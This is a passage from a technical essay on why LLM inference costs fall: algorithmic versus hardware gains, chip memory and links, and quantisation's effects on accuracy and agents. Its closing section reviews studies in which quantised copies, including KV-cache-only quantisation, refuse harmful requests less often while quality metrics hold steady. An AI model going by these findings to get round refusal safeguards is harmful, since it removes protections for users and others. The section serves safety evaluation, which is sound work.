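The weights are a matter of judgement. Tadepalli gives the price-based estimate half the total weight because it is the only one that concerns inference, but he criticises it for relying on a few open models over a short period. The other three estimates average just under twofold. He also describes hardware progress as 1.3-fold a year but uses a figure of 3.2, which comes from dividing by 1.43. Dividing by 1.3 instead would raise his average only to 2.6.

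### Why training efficiency is a different quantity

Three of Tadepalli's four estimates concern training. In the best known of these, Ho and colleagues (2024) examined 231 language models and found that the computing needed to train a model to a given performance halved every 8.4 months. Inference efficiency concerns the computing needed for each request after training, and it can move in the opposite direction from training efficiency.

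A developer can, for example, train a small model on far more text so that it matches a larger one. This costs more than training the larger model, but the small model is cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times more computing for training can cut the computing needed for inference about tenfold. Some of the fall that the price-based method attributes to algorithms may therefore come from larger training budgets.

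When a developer balances model size against training data efficiently, model size grows roughly with the square root of training computing. A threefold saving in training would therefore shrink the model, and with it the computing per token, by a factor of only about 1.7. A threefold fall in inference costs would need other sources as well, so the agreement Tadepalli notes between the training and inference figures shouldn't be taken as confirmation of either.

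A much higher estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year, is for the fall between 2023 and 2025 in the training compute needed to match a score another developer had already reached. Unlike the first developer, later ones can train on the earlier model's outputs and teach a model to reason at length, which raises its score with little extra training but makes its answers longer. With reasoning switched on, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's older Qwen2.5-72B after about a tenth of the training compute. It cost more to run, though, because its price per token was similar and it wrote many more tokens.

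### Better scores for more money

The same trade-off appears among the best models. *The Price of Progress* attributes the 3- to 18-fold yearly rise in the cost of running record-holding models to the much greater computing needed to gain the last few points. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the best result costs ten times as much as before.

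To see how much of the progress came from spending, the researchers reversed their equation to estimate how fast scores rose over time, first without accounting for cost and then among models that cost the same to run. For models on the price-performance frontier, the yearly rise on GPQA was 1.30 logit points in the first estimate and 0.68 in the second. At those rates, a score of 50% would become 79% after a year if spending could grow as it did, but only 66% on a constant budget. About half of the measured progress on GPQA was therefore associated with higher spending.

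The effect was smaller on the other tests. The yearly rise dropped from 2.6 to 2.2 on AIME and from 1.1 to 0.89 on SWE-bench. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning helped more with mathematics and software, and that it does not directly make each answer more expensive. This fits poorly with Ord's view that such training works largely by using longer outputs. The evidence is too limited to show which view is right, since the SWE-bench figure comes from 13 observations.

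These costs also affect research. A single run of SWE-bench costs thousands of dollars for some models, and OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The researchers worry that independent groups will no longer be able to check the best models, and that only well-funded users will have access to them.

### What the algorithmic share contains

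The algorithmic factor is a residual, the part of the fall left over after accounting for the known causes. It includes storing weights with fewer bits (quantisation), training small models on the outputs of large ones (distillation), using only part of a model for each token (sparsity), serving many users efficiently, training on better data, and giving shorter answers. If the assumptions fail, it also includes hardware gains beyond the assumed rate, thinner margins among open-weight hosts, and the effect of larger training budgets.

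The computing needed for each token depends mainly on a model's active parameters, the ones it uses for that token. In their blog post, Gundlach and colleagues therefore split the residual into improvements that reduce the number of active parameters needed for a given score, such as distillation and sparsity, and improvements that lower the cost per parameter, such as reusing the KV cache.

Even this simple division is blurred, because the post calculates cost per parameter by dividing the price by a model's total parameters, not its active ones. A sparse model leaves many of its parameters idle at any moment, so sparsity also seems to lower the cost per parameter, and the calculation counts its effect twice.

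Comparing finished models does not isolate the effect of any one technique either. In *The Price of Progress*, sparse open-weight models offer the best value at moderate and high scores on GPQA, while dense models offer the best value at the lowest scores. But the sparse models are often newer and may have better data and training, so the paper does not attribute the gap to sparsity. Companies seldom publish how many bits they use, how many requests they process together or how well they use their chips, and readers cannot work these out from a price list.

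Even better data wouldn't divide the fall in cost cleanly between techniques, because their savings overlap. For example, leaving out the KV cache, two changes could each make the model with 32 billion parameters cheaper to run on an H200 chip: storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16, and serving 300 users together instead of one. For a single user, reading the weights takes 13.3 milliseconds per token at 16 bits and 6.7 at 8 bits, so quantisation halves the cost. With 300 users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, at about 0.065 milliseconds per token, and storing the weights in 8 bits saves nothing if the chip still calculates in 16 bits.

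The two changes together cut the cost about 206-fold. If the host quantises first, quantisation accounts for a factor of 2 and batching for a factor of 103. If it batches first, batching accounts for the full 206. Both ways of dividing the saving are correct, so the savings that researchers measure for each technique separately cannot be multiplied together to explain the fall in price.

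## What better chips contribute

*The Price of Progress* measures hardware progress as growth in arithmetic per dollar. But a new chip can also lower the cost of inference by reading its memory faster, holding more in memory, or exchanging data with other chips faster. An estimate that leaves these out may overstate how much of the savings came from algorithms rather than chips.

### Arithmetic per dollar

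Epoch AI divided the peak arithmetic speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Between 2023 and 2025, this performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%). It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved from Nvidia's Hopper chips (including the H100 and H200) to the next generation, Blackwell.

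Using the average rate barely changes the earlier split, lowering the algorithmic factor on GPQA from 3.2 to 3.1. Using the doubling from the Blackwell period instead would lower the factor to 2.3, which is probably too low because hosts still run older chips alongside new ones.

A chip's peak arithmetic rate is a poor guide to its real speed. Blackwell Ultra, a revised Blackwell chip, can do 1.5 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the original, with the same memory bandwidth. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) measured only a 1.1-fold speedup at 4 bits, which they thought might be due to immature software. At 8 bits, where the two chips have equal arithmetic rates on paper, the new one was up to 1.5 times faster, possibly because it has more memory.

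### The H100 and the H200

Comparing the H200 with the H100 nearly isolates the effect of memory. Both chips have the same arithmetic speed, but the H200 raises memory bandwidth from 3.35 to 4.8 terabytes per second and capacity from 80 to 141 GB, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

The H200 should therefore be no faster than the H100 in prefill and up to 43% faster in decode with one user. The gain can be much larger with many users, because the H200 has more memory for their KV caches. Llama 3 70B takes up 70 GB at 8 bits, which leaves 10 GB for KV caches on an H100 and 71 GB on an H200. If each user has a 4,000-token conversation, which takes 1.3 GB, the H100 has room for 7 users and the H200 has room for 54.

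A promise of fast replies lowers these numbers. For each new token, the chip has to read the weights and every user's cache, so the most users it can serve at a given speed is:

users = (bandwidth ÷ tokens per second per user − bytes of weights) ÷ bytes of cache per user

The memory limit still applies, so the host can serve whichever number is smaller:

| Tokens per second per user | Users on an H100 | Users on an H200 |
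|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 | 54 |
| 45 | 3 | 28 |
| 60 | 0 | 7 |

The H100 cannot read the weights fast enough to generate 60 tokens per second. Two chips with the same arithmetic speed can therefore differ in performance by 43% or ninefold, or one may be unable to reach the required speed at all, depending on how many people share them and how fast each reply must be.

Real chips fall short of these ceilings. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* fitted a similar model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight AI model, and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth. Time spent moving data between chips probably caused some of the bandwidth shortfall.

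*Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the investment firm Wing VC, puts the H200's throughput on Llama 70B at "up to 1.9x" the H100's. This is a best case and probably Nvidia's own figure, so it is weak evidence for the size of the gain. But the reported gain is larger than bandwidth alone would give, which fits the idea that the larger memory helps by making room for more users.

### Faster links between chips

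Large models need many chips, which have to exchange data for every token. Most of the largest open-weight models use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the weights. A host can spread the weights over many chips and send each token to the chips that hold the weights it uses.

Splitting one copy of a model's weights across more chips saves memory reads, as Patel and colleagues explain. DeepSeek R1 has about 670 GB of weights at 8 bits. If 32 chips share one copy, each holds 21 GB, but if they work as four separate groups of eight, each group needs its own copy and each chip holds 84 GB. Sharing works well only if the links between chips are fast. In Nvidia's ordinary servers, eight chips exchange data at 900 GB per second each, but traffic to other servers runs at 50 to 100 GB per second. Nvidia's NVL72 racks connect 72 chips at the higher speed.

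The B200 and GB200 are similar Blackwell chips, but B200s come in servers of eight and GB200s in racks of 72. When each user received 60 tokens per second, a GB200 produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200. At 130 tokens per second, that advantage nearly disappeared, and the rack cost more per token. At that speed, the chips can serve only a few users at a time, which creates too little traffic to need the rack's faster links between chips.

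The racks also show little benefit in results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark. NVIDIA's Chinese-language page *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* lists DeepSeek R1 results of about 8,800 tokens per second per chip for a server of eight B300s and about 8,700 for GB300s in racks. It gives no response speed for these results. If the runs had no strict speed requirement, they could use batches large enough for eight chips to share the weights efficiently.

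### An index that counts all four

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index on 9 November 2026. The index accounts for memory and links as well as arithmetic. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), it estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once while running AI agents. Each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones.

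Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with chip sales. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the agentic capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while their peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Both totals rise when companies buy more chips, and neither measures performance per dollar. Dividing the first by the second shows that the average unit of arithmetic came with 1.8 times as much inference capacity as a year earlier. Blackwell chips made up half of the arithmetic but 73% of the inference capacity.

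Li models what each chip could do, regardless of how mature its software is, so better serving software cannot raise the index. But the index also includes the full benefit of chip features that software must be adapted to use. In a check with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half of the modelled throughput. Patel and colleagues found that the H200 already ran close to its theoretical peak on DeepSeek R1. If older chips generally come closer to their modelled speed, the index overstates the gain from new ones.

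In the index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200. Cost figures in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* imply about $2.30 an hour for a GB300 and $1.22 for an H200, so the GB300 provides about 4.2 times as much capacity per dollar. At Epoch's purchase prices, a GB300 provides only 2.3 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar as an H100, so a comparison of arithmetic alone would leave out almost half of the modelled gain.

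This could greatly change the split between hardware and algorithms. If the hosts' hardware had improved 1.8 times faster than arithmetic per dollar, the yearly hardware factor would be about 2.6 instead of 1.49, and the algorithmic factor on GPQA would drop from 3.1 to 1.7. That correction is probably too large, because GPQA questions are short and the index is calculated for very long texts, which need much more memory. The periods also overlap only partly. In Epoch's earlier model, which did not explicitly represent the links between chips, world inference capacity grew about 3.4-fold a year for both short and long texts, no faster than arithmetic. The hidden hardware gain may therefore be small for ordinary questions and large for agents.

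### Chip generations at the same response speed

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that measures how many tokens a chip produces while giving each user a set speed. The chip makers supply machines, and their engineers help to tune them, but SemiAnalysis runs the tests and publishes the code. Its results differ enormously:

| New chip | Old chip | Model | Tokens per second per user | Gain in throughput per chip | Gain in tokens per dollar |
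|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | H200 | Kimi K2, 1 trillion parameters | three speeds | 2.1–2.5× | 1.2–1.4× |
| GB300 rack | B200 | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 72 | 4.7× | 3.5× |
| GB300 rack | H200 | Kimi K3 | 107 | 169× | 90× |
| GB300 rack | H200 | Kimi K3 | 318 | 43× | 22× |
| Blackwell racks | Hopper | DeepSeek R1 | 40 | – | 9.7× |
| Blackwell racks | Hopper | DeepSeek R1 | 116 | up to 100× | 65× |

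The 169-fold gain is mostly because the model is too big for the older machine. At 4 bits, Kimi K3's weights take up 1,400 GB, while a server of eight H200s has 1,128 GB and a GB300 rack has about 20,000 GB. The H200 could run only about one session at a time, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* notes that Hopper chips struggle with this workload. DeepSeek R1 has a milder version of this problem, because its 670 GB do not fit into the 640 GB of eight H100s. A second *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* from SemiAnalysis compares the GB300 with the B200. Eight B200s have 1,440 GB, so Kimi K3's weights alone would nearly fill one server.

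The B300 and the H200 are a fairer comparison, since both come in servers of eight that can hold Kimi K2. SemiAnalysis found that, at the slowest of three response speeds, a B300 produced 2,181 tokens per second and an H200 produced 867. But the B300 costs about 1.85 times as much per hour, so each token was only 26% cheaper. At the fastest speed, the saving was 14%. For a model that already fits on the old chips, a new generation may save less than peak arithmetic per dollar suggests.

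Software can also change the ranking. SemiAnalysis found that AMD's MI355X, running AMD's own serving software, beat the GB300 rack on performance per dollar when a reply could take 40 to 60 seconds.

### Tenfold claims from the maker

Nvidia usually makes its claims about the conditions in which old chips do worst. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput* reports the company's claim that Blackwell produces up to 80 times as many tokens per megawatt as Hopper on Kimi K3, at about 215 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis' own figures give 72 times at 212 tokens per second, so the claim holds up fairly well, but it is a poor guide to the gain on a model that an H200 can run comfortably.

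There is less independent evidence for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. In February 2026, TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) reported Nvidia's advance claim of another tenfold improvement. In November, NVIDIA (2026) announced that Rubin led a new MLPerf test of agentic inference. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* puts the gain over the GB300 at more than tenfold per watt on Kimi K3 at equal response speed, while Digital Citizen's headline figure is 30-fold. The ServerNews figure comes from preliminary results that MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, had not yet confirmed.

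Epoch's index puts Rubin at only about 2.2 times the GB300's capacity per chip. The per-watt figure measures something different, and testing at a strict response speed can inflate the ratio. To estimate how much cheaper its tokens will become, a host needs the cost per token at the speed it sells, which a per-watt claim does not give.

### Gains that belong to both sides

Unlike Hopper chips, Blackwell chips can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers. On the original Blackwell chips, 4-bit calculations run twice as fast as 8-bit ones, but they are useful only if a model still gives good answers after its developer or host converts it to 4 bits.

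If arithmetic is the bottleneck, converting the model to 4 bits while keeping the Hopper chip saves nothing, because the chip still calculates at higher precision. Buying the Blackwell chip but keeping the model at 8 bits leaves the chip's 4-bit units idle. Doing both makes the calculation twice as fast as running at 8 bits on the Blackwell chip. As with quantisation and batching, whichever change an analyst counts second gets credit for the whole doubling. Averaging over the two orders, which is only a convention, gives each change a factor of 1.4.

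In Patel and colleagues' tests, GB300 racks produced up to 65 times as many tokens per chip as H100s when both ran DeepSeek R1 at 8 bits, and up to 100 times as many when the GB300s used 4 bits and the H100s stayed at 8. If the two maximums are comparable, switching to 4 bits increased output by a factor of about 1.5. The 8-bit runs scored very slightly higher on a set of school mathematics problems, but those problems are easy, and the loss of accuracy at 4 bits could be larger on harder work.

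Epoch's measure of arithmetic per dollar multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. A chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision gets the same score, so any saving from 4-bit arithmetic is counted in the algorithmic share. NVIDIA claims a 20-fold rise in the number of AI agents per megawatt, but attributes it to the 72-chip links, 4-bit formats and serving software together.

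### When chips improve and prices rise

A higher hourly cost can cancel the savings from a faster chip. SemiAnalysis' figures imply that the B300 costs about $2.26 an hour and is two and a half times as fast as the H200. If the B300's hourly cost rose to $3.07 while the H200's stayed at $1.22, the B300 would lose its whole 26% cost advantage.

Part of the hourly cost is the chip maker's profit. Patel and colleagues put Nvidia's gross margin at 75%, which means it sells chips for four times what they cost to make. Hosts add their own margin. The cloud company Crusoe charged $5.40 per million output tokens for DeepSeek R1, and Patel and colleagues estimate that serving them cost Crusoe at most $2.96 on H200s with the best software. This estimate leaves out idle time, so the true margin is smaller, but the gap suggests that open-weight prices can stay well above hardware costs.

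A memory shortage would raise costs most for the newest chips, since a GB300 carries about 3.5 times as much memory as an H100. Higher rents for existing chips would raise the price of tokens even if the technology stayed the same. Epoch's chip-price series ends in 2025 and uses a single price for most chips, so it would not show either effect in 2026.

Demand could push prices up as well. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the number of tokens people want at current prices grows about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the capacity to produce them. The demand figure is rough because the token counts behind it, from Google and other providers, do not show how large the models were. But Anthropic had already reduced usage quotas at peak hours, and its compute spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch expects a shortage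 to raise the price of tokens from the largest models, while everyday users move to smaller models that soon match what the large ones can do now.

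## Quantisation: storing and computing with fewer bits

Quantisation means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 different values, but a 4-bit number can take only 16. Rounding a model's weights from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the model to little more than a quarter of its size, often with little loss of accuracy. The saving does not depend on having many users, so people who run models on their own machines benefit fully.

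### Rounding a group of weights

The simplest method works on small groups of weights. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, use groups of 128. For each group, the software finds the smallest and largest weight and divides the range between them into equal steps. With b bits there are 2^b levels, so:

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) ÷ (2^b − 1)

The software then stores each weight as the number of the nearest level:

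code = (weight − smallest weight) ÷ step, rounded to a whole number

When the model runs, the chip turns each code back into an approximate weight:

restored weight = smallest weight + step × code

Take a group of four weights, −0.30, −0.07, 0.12 and 0.45. At 4 bits there are 15 steps, each of 0.75 ÷ 15 = 0.05:

| Weight | Position in steps | Code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
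| −0.30 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| −0.07 | 4.6 | 5 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| 0.12 | 8.4 | 8 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |

Suppose the last weight is 4.20 instead of 0.45. The step grows to 0.30, and −0.07 and 0.12 both round to zero. A single outlier makes the other weights in its group less accurate, so with smaller groups, each outlier affects fewer weights.

Smaller groups also take more memory, because the software stores a step and a smallest weight for each group. With groups of 64, these two 16-bit numbers add half a bit per weight. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) lists 4.5 bits per weight for a "4-bit" format with groups of 64, and 5 bits for groups of 32.

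### Weights, activations and the KV cache

If a host quantises only the weights, the chip reads less from memory but still restores the weights to 16 bits before multiplying. To save arithmetic, the host must also quantise the activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from one layer to the next. These differ for every prompt, so the chip has to round them while the model runs. Quantising the KV cache is a separate choice and matters most for long texts.

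Rounding activations can make a model's answer to a question depend on which other questions are in the same batch. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports this effect with LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method that rounds both weights and activations. In each of six models, the number of answers changed by rearranging the batch was between 57% and 119% of the number changed by switching from 16 bits. A 4-bit method that did not round activations had no such effect.

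### Floating-point formats

Newer chips can calculate directly with 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers. The values these formats can represent are closer together near zero, where most weights are. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and, usually, a few bits for precision. The 8-bit format, FP8, comes in two versions. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three precision bits, while E5M2 has five and two, so it covers a wider range less precisely. The usual 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

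A 4-bit format therefore needs a separate scale for each small block of numbers. In MXFP4, an open standard, 32 numbers share one 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. That comes to 4.25 bits per weight. In Nvidia's NVFP4, 16 numbers share an FP8 scale, and one more scale covers the whole matrix, for a total of about 4.5 bits per weight.

The finer scale helps with the four sample weights. Mapping 0.45 to 6, the format's highest value, needs a scale of 0.075. NVFP4 can come close to that, so the weights return as about −0.30, −0.075, 0.11 and 0.45. MXFP4's usual rule gives a scale of 1/16, so they return as −0.25, −0.06, 0.125 and 0.375. Kaya's measurements also support using finer scales. In all three models tested, converting a finished model to MXFP4 degraded it more than rounding it to equal steps at 4.5 bits, judged by how well the copy predicted the original's replies.

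Companies already distribute models in these formats. *QUASAR* (2026), a paper on training models for low precision, cites NVIDIA's published NVFP4 copy of Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer 30B.

### What four bits save

At exactly 4 bits per weight, the model with 32 billion parameters would shrink from 64 GB to 16 GB. At 4.5 bits it takes 18 GB, which fits on a 32 GB graphics card with room for a KV cache. On an H200, this raises the maximum speed for one user from 75 to 267 tokens per second, a 3.6-fold gain. In a 32,000-token conversation, however, the chip also reads 8.4 GB of cache for each token, and the gain drops to 2.7-fold unless the host quantises the cache too.

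Measured gains can be smaller than the formula suggests. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that 8-bit weights raised the speed of an 8-billion-parameter model from 23 to 37 tokens per second, a factor of 1.6 rather than 2.

Shrinking the weights speeds up the chip less when many users share each reading of them. Suppose each user has a 4,000-token conversation, which takes about 1 GB of cache in this model. With 50 users, the chip reads about 116 GB per step with 16-bit weights and 70 GB with 4.5-bit weights, so the smaller weights make it only 1.7 times faster. They also leave enough memory for about 117 conversations instead of 73.

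For very short texts, the cache hardly matters. An H200 then spends more time reading weights than calculating until it serves about 206 users at once with 16-bit weights, or 58 with 4.5-bit weights. Above 206 users, calculation is the bottleneck with both weight sizes, so smaller weights alone save no time.

### Rounding after training and training for low precision

Anyone who has a model's weights can round them after training. GPTQ (2022) and AWQ (2023) made this work much better at 4 bits, and researchers still use them as standard baselines. Both run sample text through the model to choose the rounded values. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence, adjusting the remaining ones to compensate for the errors. Before rounding, AWQ scales up the weights that matter most to the model's activations so that they lose less precision.

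The alternative is quantisation-aware training, in which the developer simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) describes it as what developers try when rounding a finished model does too much damage. This method makes the finished model cheaper to run but not cheaper to train. To make training cheaper, the developer also has to compute with low-precision activations during training.

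Training helps most at very low precision. *Right On Q* (2026) trained quantised versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on text that those versions had generated. At 2 bits, its 4-billion-parameter model scored higher on average across nine benchmarks than any competing 2-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter model. The comparison comes from the method's developers, but it suggests that 2 bits are not a hard limit.

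### Where accuracy starts to drop

Liu and colleagues tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming. With 8-bit weights and activations, accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of the original. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the average score fell by 1.4 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 0.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. At 3 bits, the smaller model lost 11 points with GPTQ and 17 with AWQ.

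*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) gives a similar picture for another test of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The average covers five benchmarks, including AIME and GSM8K, a set of school word problems:

| Weights | Average score | AIME | GSM8K | Average answer, thousands of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 63.5 | 45.6 | 91.1 | 9.0 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 65.2 | 45.6 | 91.1 | 9.6 |
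| 4-bit, AWQ | 62.2 | 43.3 | 90.6 | 9.3 |
| 3-bit, GPTQ | 56.0 | 30.0 | 90.1 | 11.0 |
| 3-bit, AWQ | 57.3 | 30.0 | 90.4 | 11.0 |

At 3 bits the model loses a third of its AIME score but almost nothing on GSM8K, so testing only on an easy benchmark can miss serious damage. Its answers also get longer. A 3-bit model is at best a third faster per token than a 4-bit one, and the extra tokens cancel about half of that gain.

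Four-bit quantisation doesn't work well for every model either. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* tested the reasoning model L1 at 4 bits, found large losses on all three tests, and used only 8 bits after that. But when memory is fixed, the alternative to quantising is often a smaller model, and Liu and colleagues found that larger quantised models balanced accuracy and speed better than smaller 16-bit ones.

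Long documents are a harder test for quantised models. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models on 9,700 examples, most of which involved finding facts in long texts. Scores fell by an average of less than 1 point at 8 bits. At 4 bits, they fell by 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with NF4, a format whose 16 levels follow the typical bell-shaped distribution of weights. NF4 was the default 4-bit option in popular software, so users could get the largest loss without having chosen the format.

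The effect varied hugely between models, which the averages don't show. On a multilingual search task with long texts, NF4 lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 59 points but raised the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B's by 0.6. Losses generally grew with the length of the text, and at 4 bits they were larger in other languages than in English. A user who plans to search long documents in another language therefore can't rely on a model's good score on short English questions.

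### Does more training make a model harder to quantise?

Kumar and colleagues trained 465 small models to find out how the damage from quantisation depends on a model's size and training. They measured the loss, a model's average error in predicting text, and fitted this equation to the rise in loss after rounding:

rise in loss = C × (D^a ÷ N^b) × e^(−P ÷ c)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits after rounding, and the other letters are fitted constants. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor, so the damage grows slowly at first and then steeply. Since a and b are similar, the damage depends mainly on the number of training tokens per parameter. This is probably because a heavily trained model stores more information in each weight, so rounding destroys more of it. Past a certain point, more training text makes the quantised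 model worse, even though the 16-bit model keeps improving.

This matters for local models because developers often make small models capable by training them on far more text. Training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a training budget, but Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. Developers may therefore not get the full savings from both a smaller model and fewer bits.

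But the evidence comes from much smaller models, mostly with 30 to 220 million parameters, and the researchers checked their predictions only up to 1.7 billion. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) also disputes the explanation. It found that quantisation error in open-weight models jumped when the developer lowered the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) towards the end of training, regardless of how much text the model was trained on. If that is the main cause, developers could reduce the damage by changing how they finish training, without using less text.

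### Agents can hide the damage

Small errors have more chances to matter when an agent takes many steps, but the agent can also notice and correct them. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit agents on τ²-bench, a test of using software tools over many turns. Their final scores were statistically equivalent, but the 4-bit agents made more failed tool calls, some to tools that did not exist. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per task, and agents at both precisions recovered from errors equally well, so the extra failures rarely affected the score. They would matter more where a wrong call has consequences or each retry costs money.

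Quantisation can also change how an agent works. With 4-bit weights, final accuracy changed little in a programming test in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), but the coding model Devstral tried to run its code on 21% to 27% of problems, compared with 42% at 16 bits.

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a finding by Dong and colleagues that 4-bit models lost 1% to 3% on planning workflows and using tools, but 10% to 15% on real-world applications. The exact prompt can matter more than the number of bits. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) tested how well agents recovered when a tool failed. Depending on the prompt, an 8-bit Qwen model did anywhere from 50 points worse to 35 points better than the 4-bit version, so a comparison that uses a single prompt is weak evidence either way.

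*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models on tool use in Polish and found that performance showed no steady decline from 8 bits to 3, but collapsed at 2. Letting one 7-billion-parameter model retry malformed steps raised its success rate at 8 bits from 45% to 57%, a bigger difference than any between 3 and 8 bits.

### Refusals and other safety behaviour

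Developers usually test a model's safety before other people quantise it. If rounding changes which requests the model refuses, the results may not hold for the quantised copy that people run.

On average, 4-bit quantisation seems to change refusals little. For *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii et al., 2025), five language experts rated answers to 1,067 sensitive questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 7.4% of them at 16 bits, 7.8% at 4 bits and 13.5% at 2 bits. The 4-bit and 2-bit versions were quantised with different methods, so the number of bits may not explain the whole rise between them. A 16-bit version deliberately modified to remove its refusals gave unsafe answers to 37%.

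Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, collected about 322,000 responses from nine models and had other AI models judge them. In seven of the nine, harmful requests succeeded no more often at 4 bits than at 16 bits. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest to begin with, where the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36%.

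Quantisation may weaken refusals of harmful requests more in very small models. Abbas and colleagues gave 520 harmful instructions to eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and estimated that 4-bit quantisation raised harmful compliance by 2.6 percentage points. A detector that looked for typical refusal phrases measured a larger effect, a 4.7-point fall in refusals, but part of that came from the detection method. The 2.6-point estimate corrects for this using 100 responses labelled by two people, who often disagreed before settling on a final label.

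*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports a much more worrying result. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models in the 7-billion-parameter class or smaller. In ten combinations, refusals fell by 11 to 68 points while measures of answer quality held roughly steady or improved. Seven of the ten used 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ. By contrast, none of the six models changed its refusal rate by more than 3 points in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers. AI models did all the judging, but a second judge model confirmed all ten cases.

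Kaya's study helps explain why the results differ so much. It compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their own quantised copies, using the same prompts and fixing most of the tests in advance. On 400 prompts designed to get around refusals, Llama 3.2 3B complied 45% of the time at 16 bits and 35% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not simply become safer. Qwen2.5-3B moved in the opposite direction on a different test, which makes refusing harder. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 18% to 24% according to an AI judge, and probably by more according to Kaya's own labels. The third model showed no significant change, and neither did any 8-bit copy after correction for the number of tests.

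Kaya then took the original weights of the two models whose behaviour had shifted, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-3B, and changed them by random amounts of the same overall size as the rounding errors. Over six such versions of each model, the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors tended to reverse the change in behaviour. The direction of the change therefore depends on the particular errors in each copy, which differ even between 4-bit copies of the same model. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused 23 points less often than the original, while Kaya's showed no significant change, although the two used different prompts. Kaya also found no significant change with Q4_K_M, which matches Kadadekar's result.

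Ordinary quality checks can miss these changes. When Kaya applied only half of the rounding error to Llama 3.2 3B, the model's ability to predict text barely changed, but it complied 5.8 points less often.

A host can cause a similar change without altering the weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, quantised only the KV cache of eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and tested them on 1,894 prompts. Mistral 7B lost 15% of its refusals, while perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. No single number of bits was safe for every model. Even at 8 bits, the E5M2 format flipped about 30% of the tracked outcomes for Qwen 2.5 7B, roughly 150 times the rate for a simulated 8-bit format with evenly spaced values.

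## Distillation and smaller models that match older large ones

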